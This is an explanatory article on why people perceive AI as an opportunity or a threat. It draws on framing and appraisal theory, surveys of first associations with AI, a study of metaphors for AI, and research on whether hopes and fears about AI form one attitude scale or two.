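# Why people see AI as an opportunity or a threat: the psychology of first impressions

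## What a first impression of AI is, and what "opportunity" and "threat" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work which once took human intelligence, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or forecasting next week's sales. Almost everyone now has some reaction to the term. One person thinks of a chatbot that helped with an awkward email, another of a colleague who lost her job or a faked video of a politician. Psychologists, political scientists and management researchers have studied these reactions with surveys and experiments, often to find out why some people see an opportunity and others a threat in the same technology. In the United States, opinion in 2026 leans towards concern.

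A "first impression" of AI can mean the image that comes to mind when someone hears "AI", the judgment a person would give after thinking it over, the part of the subject a person happens to be focusing on, or a person's private estimate of what AI will do to their own job. Researchers distinguish these because they can conflict, even in the same person within a week.

### Two workers and one email

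Suppose an illustrator and an office administrator work for a publisher of school textbooks. Management sends them both the same email, announcing that from next month staff will have an AI assistant that can draft text, generate pictures and handle scheduling. Management writes that the assistant will free everyone from routine work.

The illustrator thinks of a picture she saw online that a machine had made in a style very close to hers, and she gets a sinking feeling. The administrator thinks of the chatbot that planned his sister's holiday, and he feels pleased. Each has a first association, which is the word, image or product that comes to mind first when a person hears "AI", before any considered judgment. Psychologists call the quick sense of good or bad that comes with it "affect". When people use this feeling as a shortcut for judging how risky or beneficial something is, they are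 relying on the affect heuristic.

By Friday both have thought about it. The illustrator has worked out that the assistant could do the resizing and background fills that take up her Thursdays, and that the publisher still wants a person to draw the characters, so on balance she is in favour of it. The administrator has gone through his week hour by hour and found that it is mostly scheduling, minutes and invoices, so he is against the assistant. Each now has an attitude that is the opposite of their first association. An attitude is an overall evaluation of something as good or bad, made up of beliefs and feelings.

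The standard definition in psychology, from Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, is that an attitude is a tendency to evaluate a thing with "some degree of favor or disfavor". *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) quotes that definition and also describes a common division of attitudes into thoughts, feelings and inclinations to act. It makes sense to leave inclinations out here, because many researchers want to know whether using AI changes what people think of it. Counting willingness to use AI as part of the attitude would partly settle that question by definition.

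It also matters what the attitude is about. The administrator opposes this assistant in this office but may still approve of AI in general, or of AI that reads X-rays. A researcher who asked him only about "AI" would not learn about his objection.

### Frames in messages and frames in thought

Management's email emphasised relief from routine work, though it could have emphasised costs or rival publishers that already use such tools. The side of a subject that a message makes prominent is called a message frame. The side that is prominent in a person's own thinking is called a frame in thought, and the two can differ. The illustrator took the email more or less as management meant it. The administrator recognised his own job description in "routine work", so he was worried by a phrase that management had chosen to suggest relief.

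*Structuring Strategic Problems* (Gooding, 1989), a dissertation on how managers interpret business problems, traces the idea of a frame to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Bateson compared it to a picture frame, because a viewer attends to what is inside the frame and interprets it differently from the wallpaper. The best-known demonstration of framing came from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the programmes by the number of people saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programmes by the number who would die, 78% preferred the gamble.

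Gooding argues that wording has its effect through the structure a reader puts on the problem, and that another reader may structure the same problem differently. On this view, the frame is not in the wording itself, even though the wording is what the experimenters altered.

People can also see a situation as a problem or an opportunity without acting differently as a result. In a 1985 experiment that Gooding reviews, James Fredrickson gave MBA students and executives a business case that described the situation as either a "problem" or an "opportunity". The students drew up more comprehensive plans when they read "problem". A check confirmed that the executives had also taken in the label, but the actions they recommended did not differ significantly between the two versions.

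### Where "opportunity or threat" comes from

The pairing of "opportunity" and "threat" comes from research on business strategy. In the early 1980s, researchers began to notice how differently executives interpreted the ambiguous events they regularly faced. Gooding recounts a 1982 study by Meyer of hospital administrators during a physicians' strike. One administrator saw the strike as a crisis, tried to wait it out and lost a lot of money. Another saw it as a "good experiment", quickly adapted the hospital's operations and made a profit. Meyer attributed such differences to the shared beliefs within each hospital. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, so the case cannot establish that seeing the strike as an experiment led to the profit, but it shows why researchers wanted to know where such interpretations come from.

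In *Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987), the management researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson gave "opportunity" and "threat" three attributes each. An opportunity looks positive, will probably bring a gain and leaves one with "a fair amount of control". A threat looks negative, will probably bring a loss and leaves one with "relatively little control" (both quoted in George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006, *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*). Both labels are judgments about a situation, so two people can sincerely apply different ones to the same email. According to *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review of this literature, Dutton and Jackson's scheme is the most widely used for sorting such issues.

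In Dutton and Jackson's account, people label something by comparing it with a typical member of a category. Once enough features match, they apply the label and assume the rest. In Gooding's example, someone who sees a white, long-necked bird on the water takes it for a swan and assumes it has large wings without having seen them. Similarly, a manager who has settled on "threat" will fill gaps in the information with whatever usually goes with threats. Management's email, for instance, contained nothing about redundancies. The administrator, who has already decided that the assistant is a threat, takes that omission as a bad sign, while the illustrator doesn't notice it.

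Jackson and Dutton (1988), in *Discerning Threats and Opportunities*, tested these ideas in two studies. They first identified which characteristics general managers and strategic planners associate with each label. The three expected attributes distinguished the labels best. Some other characteristics, such as being "a major issue", went with both labels, and some, such as being "a crisis", went with only one. If threat and opportunity were simple opposites, each characteristic of one would have its reverse in the other, so Jackson and Dutton concluded that the two labels are not necessarily opposite ends of a single scale.

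In their second study, Jackson and Dutton gave graduates of an MBA programme eight scenarios, each about a different business issue. They varied the information so that it was sometimes typical of a threat or an opportunity and sometimes ambiguous. The graduates labelled the issues largely as predicted, reporting a threat when the information was typical of one. But they responded more to characteristics typical of threats than to those typical of opportunities, and Jackson and Dutton took this as a sign of a "threat bias". If ordinary employees share this bias, an announcement with one promising detail and one worrying detail will tend to leave them worried.

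In the experiment, the effect of the information varied between scenarios. Each issue always appeared at the same place in the order, so Jackson and Dutton could not tell whether the issues or the order caused the variation. The cues were also rather blunt, since a scenario that includes the word "positive" and the phrase "much to gain, but little to lose" comes close to calling the issue an opportunity.

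Gooding's own experiment partly addresses that second worry. He gave 180 managers from 98 car-parts suppliers plainer business facts, such as whether raw material costs were rising or falling, and let them interpret the facts themselves. Whether the facts suggested gain or loss was consistently the best predictor of the label they chose. A manager's habitual way of looking at problems did not predict the label, even when the facts were ambiguous, though Gooding doubted his measure of habit, which only separated managers who look inside the firm from those who look outside it. He then supplied further facts that clashed with the earlier ones. Managers whose earlier facts had been ambiguous were more willing to reinterpret them than those whose earlier facts had pointed one way. The effect was small, but it fits the illustrator's week, since a vague email leaves an impression that later information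 can overturn fairly easily.

Other work supports the idea that people judge threat and opportunity separately. Anderson and Nichols (2007), in *Information gathering and changes in threat and opportunity perceptions*, followed managers as they looked into an ambiguous issue. Managers came to see more of a threat the longer they searched, and less of one the more diverse their information was. Neither changed how much of an opportunity they saw.

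Dutton and Jackson's list of three attributes has held up less well. George and colleagues point out that later studies support only two distinct dimensions, gain or loss of resources and gain or loss of control. "Positive or negative" did not show up as a third, perhaps because people who expect to gain from a situation rarely call it negative. Scores on the two dimensions correlate at 0.50 to 0.56, which means that one accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the other, so a person can expect a gain on one and a loss on the other. The illustrator might finish more pages and earn more with the assistant, yet have less say over how the pages look. George and colleagues argue that decision makers who fear losing resources become more willing to try something risky, while those who fear losing control fall back on familiar routines.

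How much control matters also varies between cultures. Barr and Glynn (2004), in *Cultural variations in strategic issue interpretation*, surveyed 276 American and international respondents. Those from cultures that strongly dislike uncertainty were more sensitive to whether an issue was controllable when judging it a threat or an opportunity.

### What is at stake, and can I cope?

The managers in these studies were judging issues for a firm, whereas the illustrator and the administrator are judging for themselves. An older theory, the account of stress by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, deals with this personal kind of judgment. It is based on appraisal, a person's judgment of what an event means for them. In primary appraisal, people ask whether they stand to gain or be harmed. In secondary appraisal, they ask what they can do about it and whether they have enough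 skills, money and help. Despite its name, secondary appraisal need not come later or matter less, and each appraisal can change the other.

The illustrator has her commissions at stake, and some tedious hours that she would be glad to lose. Her sense of herself as a person who draws is also at stake, though it is harder to put a value on, and damage to it would be what psychologists call an identity threat. When she considers whether she can cope, she can count on an art director who listens to her, a choice over which tasks to hand over, and other publishers who know her work.

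The administrator stands to lose his salary and to gain a less boring day. He has no say in how the office runs, nobody has mentioned training, and at fifty-eight he doubts that anyone else would hire him. Suppose the office manager now asks him to run the new AI assistant for the whole department. He still has about as much at stake, because his salary depends on how the change goes, but he now feels better able to cope with it. That may be enough to turn a threat into something he looks forward to.

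Both theories include control, but Dutton and Jackson made it part of what "opportunity" and "threat" mean, so a likely loss that someone can easily prevent is hardly a threat. Lazarus and Folkman treated control as a separate question, which is more useful for explaining why two people with the same amount to lose react differently. An appraisal is also different from an attitude, since the administrator can think AI is good for the world and still expect to lose his job to it.

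Lazarus and Folkman's nearest equivalent to an opportunity is a "challenge", a demanding event from which a person expects gain or growth. Yu, Li and Fan (2023) point out in *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity* that, under this theory, a person can appraise the same event as both a challenge and a threat, so researchers studying AI have to measure the two separately.

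### How researchers measure impressions

The simplest way to measure a first impression of AI is to ask an open question, such as "What comes to mind first when you hear 'AI'?" This captures the person's first association in their own words, but the answers have to be sorted, and an answer such as "robot" does not show whether the person likes robots.

In a forced-choice question, people pick from a short list of answers. For example, the Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they feel more excited, more concerned, or equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life. The results are easy to compare from year to year, but they show little about how strongly people feel or which use of AI they had in mind.

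On a rating scale, people mark how far they agree with a series of statements. This lets researchers record the strength of a view and score favourable and unfavourable views separately. But scales with the same name may measure different things. Olpak examined 51 studies of AI attitude scales from 2022 to June 2026 and found scales with anywhere from one to six dimensions. Two scales with the same number of dimensions could still have little in common. One two-dimensional scale measured positive and negative attitudes towards AI, while another measured "operational and workforce impact" and "clinical benefits". Two surveys may therefore disagree because the people surveyed hold different views or only because the questionnaires differ.

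The choice of method can determine whether a person is recorded as seeing AI as an opportunity or a threat. An interviewer who asked an open question on Monday would have recorded the illustrator as worried and the administrator as pleased. A rating scale on Friday would have shown the reverse, and both results would have been accurate.

None of these methods alone can establish what causes an impression. That requires an experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a message or situation, so that any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the version. Yu and colleagues did this with 375 people in China who had work experience. Everyone read about a sales executive at a drinks company who works with an AI system on weekly sales forecasts. In one version the system gave only the forecast, and in the other it also explained how it had reached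 the forecast. On a scale from 1 to 7, the explanation raised average trust from 3.97 to 5.48 and challenge appraisals from 4.80 to 5.34, and it lowered threat appraisals from 2.92 to 2.65.

Yu and colleagues had also predicted that without an explanation people would see more threat than challenge, but challenge scored well above threat in both versions. This may be partly because the person in the story works alongside a forecasting system and does not lose a job to it. The comparison between versions is sound, but as is usual in experiments of this kind, the participants were imagining somebody else's office. Their reactions may differ from those of the administrator, who is reading about his own.

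## What people think of first when they hear "AI"

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people for the first time what comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were by far the most common answer, named in general or by brand by 29% of the 5,119 adults surveyed (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Only 4% gave a negative view of AI.

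Psychologists call this kind of question free association. *Mapping Mental Representations With Free Associations*, a tutorial on the method, traces it to Francis Galton, who used it in the 19th century to study how people's experiences shape their thinking and memory. Experience may explain why people named chatbots, since 49% of the people in Pew's survey used one and 87% had heard at least a little about them. The published totals don't show whether the people who used chatbots were the ones who named them.

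The 4% are the people who gave a negative view of AI when Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked "what is the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". The figure doesn't measure how many Americans feel threatened by AI. The natural answer to the question is a product, and someone who dreads AI can answer "ChatGPT" as readily as someone who loves it. To be counted among the negative views, a person more or less had to ignore the question and give a verdict. Two questions later, the same people judged how AI would affect society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative effect while 16% expected a positive one.

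Familiar worries were also rare among the first answers. Jobs, scams and technology companies each came to mind for about 1% of people. The illustrator at the textbook publisher, who thought of a machine-made picture in her own style, would probably have been counted under "images and videos", along with people who thought of a funny cat clip, and the results would not have shown her dismay.

Before this question, Pew had asked only one other about AI, which was how much people had heard about it, so the AI questions had not yet prompted them to think about benefits or harms. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, so the ranking of chatbots is clear, but the order of robots, images and generative AI is uncertain. A further 16% gave answers that fitted none of Pew's categories, and 8% gave no answer.

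### How the question changes the answer

Robots were more prominent a few years earlier. In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what first came to mind when they thought of AI. In their own words, people most often mentioned chatbots, robots and virtual assistants. When they then chose from a list of ten options, 20% picked robotic automation systems, 13% text-generation tools and 10% customer-support chatbots. Robotics came first partly because YouGov split the chatbot-like answers between two options, which together drew 23%. Americans aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults leaned towards text-generation tools.

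YouGov's 20% and Pew's 8% come from questions too different to show whether fewer people now think of robots. Better evidence comes from the British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, which has repeatedly asked people for one word about AI. "Robot" came up 228 times in 2022, 151 times in 2023 and 103 times in 2024, while "scary" rose from 292 mentions in 2022 to 444 in 2024. These are counts, not percentages, and the sample sizes varied, but a change in sample size alone could not make one count rise and the other fall.

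The British researchers asked people for the word that best represents how they *feel* about AI, and got far more negative answers than Pew did. Of 3,225 valid answers in 2024, "scary" made up about 14% and "worried" 9%, followed by "unsure" and "concerned". "Good" was the only clearly positive word in the top twelve, with under 4%. British and American opinion may differ, but the gap is so wide that much of it is probably due to the British survey asking for a feeling and Pew asking for a type of technology.

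In July 2019, Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. One question was "What feelings or emotions come to mind" on hearing the phrase "Artificial Intelligence (AI)". Professional coders labelled each answer with one or more of 92 codes, and the researchers sorted the most common codes into the four groups named in the paper's title. An answer such as "fear and excited at the same time" counted as both "worrying" and "exciting". The table gives the percentage of people in each country whose answer fell into each group.

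| Country | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 17 | 9 | 31 | 22 |
| Canada | 14 | 9 | 33 | 21 |
| United States | 15 | 7 | 30 | 19 |
| France | 10 | 11 | 31 | 20 |
| South Korea | 6 | 19 | 14 | 38 |
| Brazil | 23 | 14 | 21 | 34 |
| India | 36 | 18 | 9 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 11 | 11 | 19 |

In the United States, worry was about twice as common as excitement, while in India excitement was four times as common as worry. South Koreans were the least excited but the most likely to call AI useful, and many mentioned home automation or an assistant on their phone. Some of the contrast comes from the samples, which were drawn from online panels. In Brazil, India and Nigeria these panels lean towards city dwellers, and Kelley and colleagues warn that Indian panel members are known for giving answers they think will please.

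About a quarter of the answers were "futuristic", meaning that people who had been asked for an emotion mentioned robots, advanced technology or the future. In 2019, many people had heard about AI but had not used it. When asked where they had learned about it, 45% named social media and 40% named films or television shows, but only 13% named their own use of products that contain AI. The survey is a useful record of impressions from before chatbots were common, but it is a poor guide to impressions now.

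When researchers ask about consequences, the answers change again. The polling firm Change Research asked Americans an open question about how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. Roughly one in five of those who answered mentioned workers being replaced, jobs being automated or wealth becoming concentrated, according to *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*. Hardly anyone in Pew's survey had thought of jobs first. People can worry about an effect of AI even if it isn't the first thing they think of when they hear the word.

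### Twelve thousand metaphors

People can name an AI product without revealing much about how they regard it. To learn more about their views, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people for metaphors in *From tools to thieves*. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and collected twelve months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Each participant read that some people use metaphors for abstract concepts, then answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" in the form "AI is like … because …". The researchers told participants that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking.

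Some participants might have had a chatbot write their answer. To guard against this, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, asked ChatGPT the same question 100 times and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. That left 11,790 usable metaphors.

To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then found 50 groups of metaphors with similar lists, covering about 80% of the answers. The researchers read through the groups and merged those that expressed the same idea, leaving 20 metaphors. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". Finally, they assigned each leftover answer to the nearest metaphor if it was similar enough,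 which raised the share of answers covered to about 90%.

No metaphor for AI dominated. The most common were a brain and a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, at 10% each. A search engine followed at 9%, then an assistant and a robot at 8% each. Another 3% of people compared AI to a teacher and 1% to a god. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared it to a thief, usually because it takes other people's writing, art or work.

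Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor for how human-like, warm and competent it made AI seem. Take "AI is a teacher". To score human-likeness, a language model estimates how probable "He is a teacher" or "She is a teacher" would be as a sentence, compared with "It is a teacher". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

human-likeness = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "he" and "she" have a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" has a probability of 0.2. The ratio is 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as human-like, so "teacher" qualifies. For "AI is a calculator", "it" would be far more probable than "he" and "she" combined, so the score would be below zero.

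To measure warmth, the researchers took a long list of words that earlier work had established as warm or cold. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words, which gave a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction, so it ranges from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm), with 0 being neutral. They measured competence the same way with a different set of words. On average, metaphors in the teacher group scored above zero on both measures, as did those in every other group except the thief group, which scored as competent but cold.

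Over the study period, the share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. The percentages for warmth and competence are less precise than they look, because on a scale from −1 to 1, a small shift is a large percentage if the starting point was close to zero.

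### How much the metaphors say about trust

After giving a metaphor, participants rated how far they agreed that AI would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people and be safe to use. Cheng and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a measure of trust. They then measured how much of the variation in participants' trust different pieces of information could explain, from 0% (no help in guessing someone's trust) to 100% (an exact prediction).

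Age, gender, ethnicity, the month of the survey and how much a person used AI tools accounted for 12% of the differences in trust. Adding which of the 20 metaphors the person had chosen raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the same steps raised the figure from 10% to 18%. A metaphor therefore adds a fair amount to what one can guess from a person's background and habits, but almost four fifths of the differences in trust remain unexplained.

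Use of AI tools was the strongest single predictor, though warmth and competence predicted trust about as strongly. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more.

None of this establishes that a warm image produces trust. People who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons, and good experiences with a chatbot could produce both the trust and the comparisons. The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just described AI as a wise old friend may feel obliged to sound trusting.

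### Problems with the metaphor study

Cheng and colleagues asked people how AI *works*, not what it will do to anyone, and a person who fears for her job can still think that AI works like a calculator. A related question about what AI *is* produced a similarly neutral result in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), where the most common definition in an American sample was a human-like computer capable of learning. Thief metaphors might have been less rare if Cheng and colleagues had asked for a metaphor for what AI is doing to the country.

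The scoring also produces some odd results. Among the examples Cheng and colleagues print, "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both count as warm. The method measures how close the words are to other words, so it can miss sarcasm, complaint and idiom. These errors matter less in an average over thousands of answers, as long as they don't mostly skew the scores in the same direction.

People aged 65 and over never make up more than 3% of participants in the study's published monthly figures, although more than a fifth of American adults are that old. About two thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers nevertheless concluded that their monthly samples were representative after checking them against the American population using standard weighting methods. The makeup of the sample may explain the surprising result that participants over 37 trusted AI more than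 younger ones did, because older people who take paid surveys online are probably unusually comfortable with technology. In the British tracker, the age difference went the other way, and the ten words that people aged 55 and over mentioned most were all negative.

The share of white participants also fell, from 74% in the first month to between 56% and 64% in the first four months of 2024. Participants of colour tended to give warmer and more human-like metaphors, so this shift could account for part of the apparent trend, unless the weighting fully corrected for it.

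Another reason for caution is that the metaphors predate a recent fall in opinion of AI. YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) found that 36% of Americans in April 2025 expected AI to have positive effects on society. That share fell to 32% in August (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and 26% in January 2026 (YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably.

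Pew Research Center (2026), however, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in the summer of 2023. That share had risen from 38% in December 2022. This makes the growing warmth of the metaphors harder to interpret. Metaphors of AI as a friend or assistant became more common in Cheng and colleagues' data between August 2023 and August 2024, but Pew's figure barely moved, from 52% to 51%. One explanation is that people were describing the chatbots companies offered, which conversed politely and called themselves assistants. People could describe them that way without worrying any less about where AI was heading.

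More recent metaphors, from Britain, sound darker. *UK Compass*, a report by the consultancy Diffusion on a December 2025 survey of UK adults, finds that people describing AI in their own words compare it to brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The brain was also near the top of the American list, but neither monsters nor fakes were among its 20 metaphors. The surveys differ in country, date and method, so finding out whether American metaphors have become darker would require repeating the original American prompt.

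### What a first association can tell us about an attitude

The first thing someone associates with "AI" is a good clue to what they have in mind when they answer a broad question about it. Two people may both tell a pollster that AI will be bad for society, one thinking of chatbots that write students' essays and the other of killer robots. They give the same answer, but different news would change their minds. For example, a safer chatbot might reassure the first person but not the second.

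People may also overlook some kinds of AI. In another poll in August 2023, YouGov described ten technologies, all of which could count as AI, and asked which ones were. 76% of Americans said that a chatbot that answers customers' questions was AI, but only 46% said the same of a fitness tracker that analyses sleep and exercise. Kelley and colleagues mention the "AI effect", an old observation that once a machine solves a problem and the solution becomes commonplace, people stop calling it AI. If so, someone may benefit from AI every day without giving it credit, because their fitness tracker doesn't come to mind when they hear "AI".

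People's reasons for choosing a word can show how they judge AI when the word alone doesn't. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants compared AI to a genie because it "can create positive and negative things". Another compared it to a dog that can be loving but may suddenly bite.

Even when people's first association with AI is a feeling, it can differ from their overall attitude. Negative words dominated the British tracker in 2024, yet when the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 10, 43% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 33% a negative one. The groups who answered the two questions were slightly different, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. A person who feels both hope and fear can express only one of them in a single word. Vocabulary may also play a part. The four most common words made up only about a third of the answers, and if worried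 people tend to choose "scary" while hopeful people divide among "useful", "clever", "exciting" and dozens more, fear will top the list even where it is not the majority view.

Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to learn whether first associations shape attitudes to AI or only accompany them. Levent Neyse and colleagues have placed a free-association test about AI in the 2026 questionnaire of the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), which surveys the same households every year. If later questionnaires also cover attitudes to AI, researchers could compare people who felt much the same about it in 2026 and see whether those who had thought of a robot grew more worried than those who had thought of a chatbot. There are no results yet, and SOEP plans to release the data in about April 2029.

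## Seeing opportunity and threat at the same time

Many survey questions, like a request for a single word, leave people no room to express both hope and fear about AI. When people are asked whether AI will do more good or more harm, they can only express more hope by expressing less fear. The illustrator at the textbook publisher feels both: she now favours the assistant on balance, but still gets a sinking feeling when she remembers the machine-made picture in her own style.

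Psychologists call this ambivalence, which means holding strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at once. John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson allowed for it in their "evaluative-space model" of attitudes. As Song, Hu and Li (2026) summarise the model in *Beyond Positive or Negative*, positive and negative evaluations can arise partly independently of each other. A person can therefore be high on one and low on the other, high on both, or low on both. Because the independence is only partial, the model also allows good news about a thing to make it seem less bad.

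Appraisal theory allows for a person to see AI as an opportunity and a threat at the same time. Surveys are needed to find out whether many people do.

### One scale or two

To find out whether hopes and fears about AI are opposites, researchers ask people how much they agree with each statement in a list, then use factor analysis to check which answers are correlated. If hopes and fears are opposites, the people who find AI exciting will also deny that it is sinister, and all the statements will form a single group, or factor.

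In *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2020) tested 32 statements about AI on 100 people and kept 20, which fell into two groups. Twelve are positive, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and mostly concern usefulness. Eight are negative, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", and cover worries such as spying and loss of control. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

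In 2021 the same researchers put the 20 statements to 304 other British adults, and they reported the results in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022). They compared a two-factor model with a one-factor model, using an index of how badly each would fit a new sample. The two-factor model fitted much better, scoring 1.01 against 2.31.

They also reversed the scores on the negative statements, so that a high score always meant a favourable view, and found a correlation of 0.40 between the positive and negative halves of the scale. People who saw more good in AI tended to see less bad in it, but the link was modest. If the two halves measured the same thing, the correlation would be close to 1, lowered only by small inconsistencies in how people answer questionnaires. Correcting for those inconsistencies with the standard formula raises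 the figure to about 0.47, which still leaves most of the variation in people's fears unexplained by their hopes.

Positive and negative attitudes toward AI also go with different traits. In another study in the same paper, people who trusted others in general had more positive views of AI's benefits, while agreeable and conscientious people were more forgiving of its drawbacks. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a survey of people training to be teachers, found a similar split. Those who knew more about AI had more positive attitudes, but knowledge was linked to negative attitudes only indirectly, through lower anxiety. If hope and fear were opposite ends of a single scale, anything that went with more hope would go with less fear to the same degree.

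These data were gathered in 2021, before chatbots were common. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) cut the list to ten statements and tested it on a representative British sample of 500 people in 2024. Positive and negative attitudes still formed two dimensions.

Survey wording may partly explain why hopes and fears about AI appear separate. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement, so they will agree that AI is exciting and also that it is sinister. A few such people in a sample make hopes and fears look more independent than they are.

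### The case for a single scale

A single score is quick to collect and easy to compare between groups or years, and it suits questions where people have to choose one side, such as whether to buy a product. Researchers also need common measures. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) complain in *Attitudes towards AI* that researchers have measured attitudes in so many improvised ways that the evidence remains inconclusive.

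In *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) set out to make a very short scale and asked 230 British adults to rate five statements from 1 to 10. Four were favourable: AI will improve my life, it will improve my work, I will use it in the future, and it is positive for humanity. The fifth said that AI is a threat to humans. Answers to the favourable statements correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.77, but the threat statement, with its scores reversed, correlated with them at only 0.15 to 0.34. Grassini dropped it, and the remaining four statements formed a single, highly consistent factor, which he confirmed with 300 American adults.

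Dropping a statement that doesn't fit is normal when building a scale, and Grassini allows that people may have misunderstood this one. But he also suggests that it may measure fear of AI rather than a general attitude. If so, the scale has one dimension because its only statement about threat was removed. Even "a threat to humans" and "positive for humanity", which sound like opposites, correlated at just 0.34. The AIAS-4 is probably best regarded as a good measure of how much opportunity people see. A low score could come from someone who fears AI or finds it useless.

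Researchers still use both approaches. Of the 51 studies of attitude scales that Olpak reviewed, 22 used two dimensions and nine used one. Other researchers had adapted Schepman and Rodway's scales seven times and Grassini's six times. Some of the one-dimensional scales cover thoughts, feelings and behaviour, so the case for a single dimension does not depend on the AIAS-4 alone.

A two-part scale helps little if researchers add the parts together. Schepman and Rodway advise against this, and *Determinants of medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* follows their advice by analysing the two scores separately. However, *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* describes a combined total score ranging from 20 to 100.

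Suppose one nurse answers "neutral" to all 20 statements. She gets 36 points for the positive statements and 24 for the negative ones, a total of 60. Another nurse agrees with all 12 positive statements, for 48 points. She also agrees with four of the negative statements and strongly agrees with the other four, which adds 12 points after reverse scoring. Her total is also 60, although she has strong views in both directions and her colleague has none.

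A single scale may also confuse caution with rejection. *When self-control is no longer a protective factor* makes this argument about high-risk work such as aviation, but as a proposal for future research, not a finding. A pilot who insists on checking an automated system may be happy to fly with it.

### Employees who see both

A low correlation between hope and fear doesn't prove that anyone holds both, since in principle everyone could hold exactly one. In *Opportunity and Threat in Parallel*, Lu, Ye and Shen (2026) therefore looked at individual employees. They surveyed 420 people in Chinese, four times between March and June 2025. The participants came from several industries, and all worked in organisations that used AI in daily tasks.

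The employees rated statements about opportunity, such as "Using AI technology offers many benefits", and about threat, such as "I worry that AI will one day replace my job". In May, 18.8% scored above the midpoint of the scale on both, 22.9% on opportunity only, 24.8% on threat only and 33.6% on neither. Opportunity and threat scores were practically uncorrelated (0.007).

Of these employees, 41.7% scored above the midpoint for opportunity and 43.6% for threat. If the two perceptions were unrelated, about 18.2% would score above the midpoint on both, and the actual figure is almost the same. It would be far lower if opportunity and threat were opposite ends of a single scale, like hot and cold on a thermometer.

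Some of the 18.8% may not be ambivalent, however. The average scores were 3.02 for opportunity and 2.99 for threat on a scale whose midpoint is 3, so many people were close to the dividing line, and someone just above it on both has no strong feelings either way. The two sets of statements also cover different subjects, so an employee can believe that AI has many benefits and that it will replace her precisely because it is so good, without feeling conflicted. Lu and colleagues add that their surveys can't show whether people hold both views at the same moment or alternate between them.

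The correlation between opportunity and threat is also near zero partly because employees differed in how much they used AI. Those whose work involved more AI saw both more opportunity (a correlation of 0.47) and more threat (0.43), which raises the correlation between the two across the whole sample. Adjusting the published correlations for AI use lowers it to about −0.24, so among employees who used AI equally, those who saw more opportunity tended to see slightly less threat. This supports Cacioppo and Berntson's "partly independent" better than it supports complete independence.

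Whether employees who used AI more saw it as more of an opportunity or more of a threat depended a good deal on personality. Among those who habitually take the initiative, heavier users saw much more opportunity than lighter users did, and hardly any more threat. Among those who rarely take the initiative, heavier users saw much more threat and hardly any more opportunity.

Seeing both also had a distinctive link with behaviour. In June, the researchers asked employees how much they were learning on their own initiative, and adjusted for how much they had been learning in April. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores typically spread around the average. An employee one standard deviation higher on opportunity reported 0.48 more learning, and one equally high on threat reported 0.32 less. By these figures, someone high on both would learn slightly more than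 average (0.16), while someone high on opportunity but low on threat would learn much more (about 0.8).

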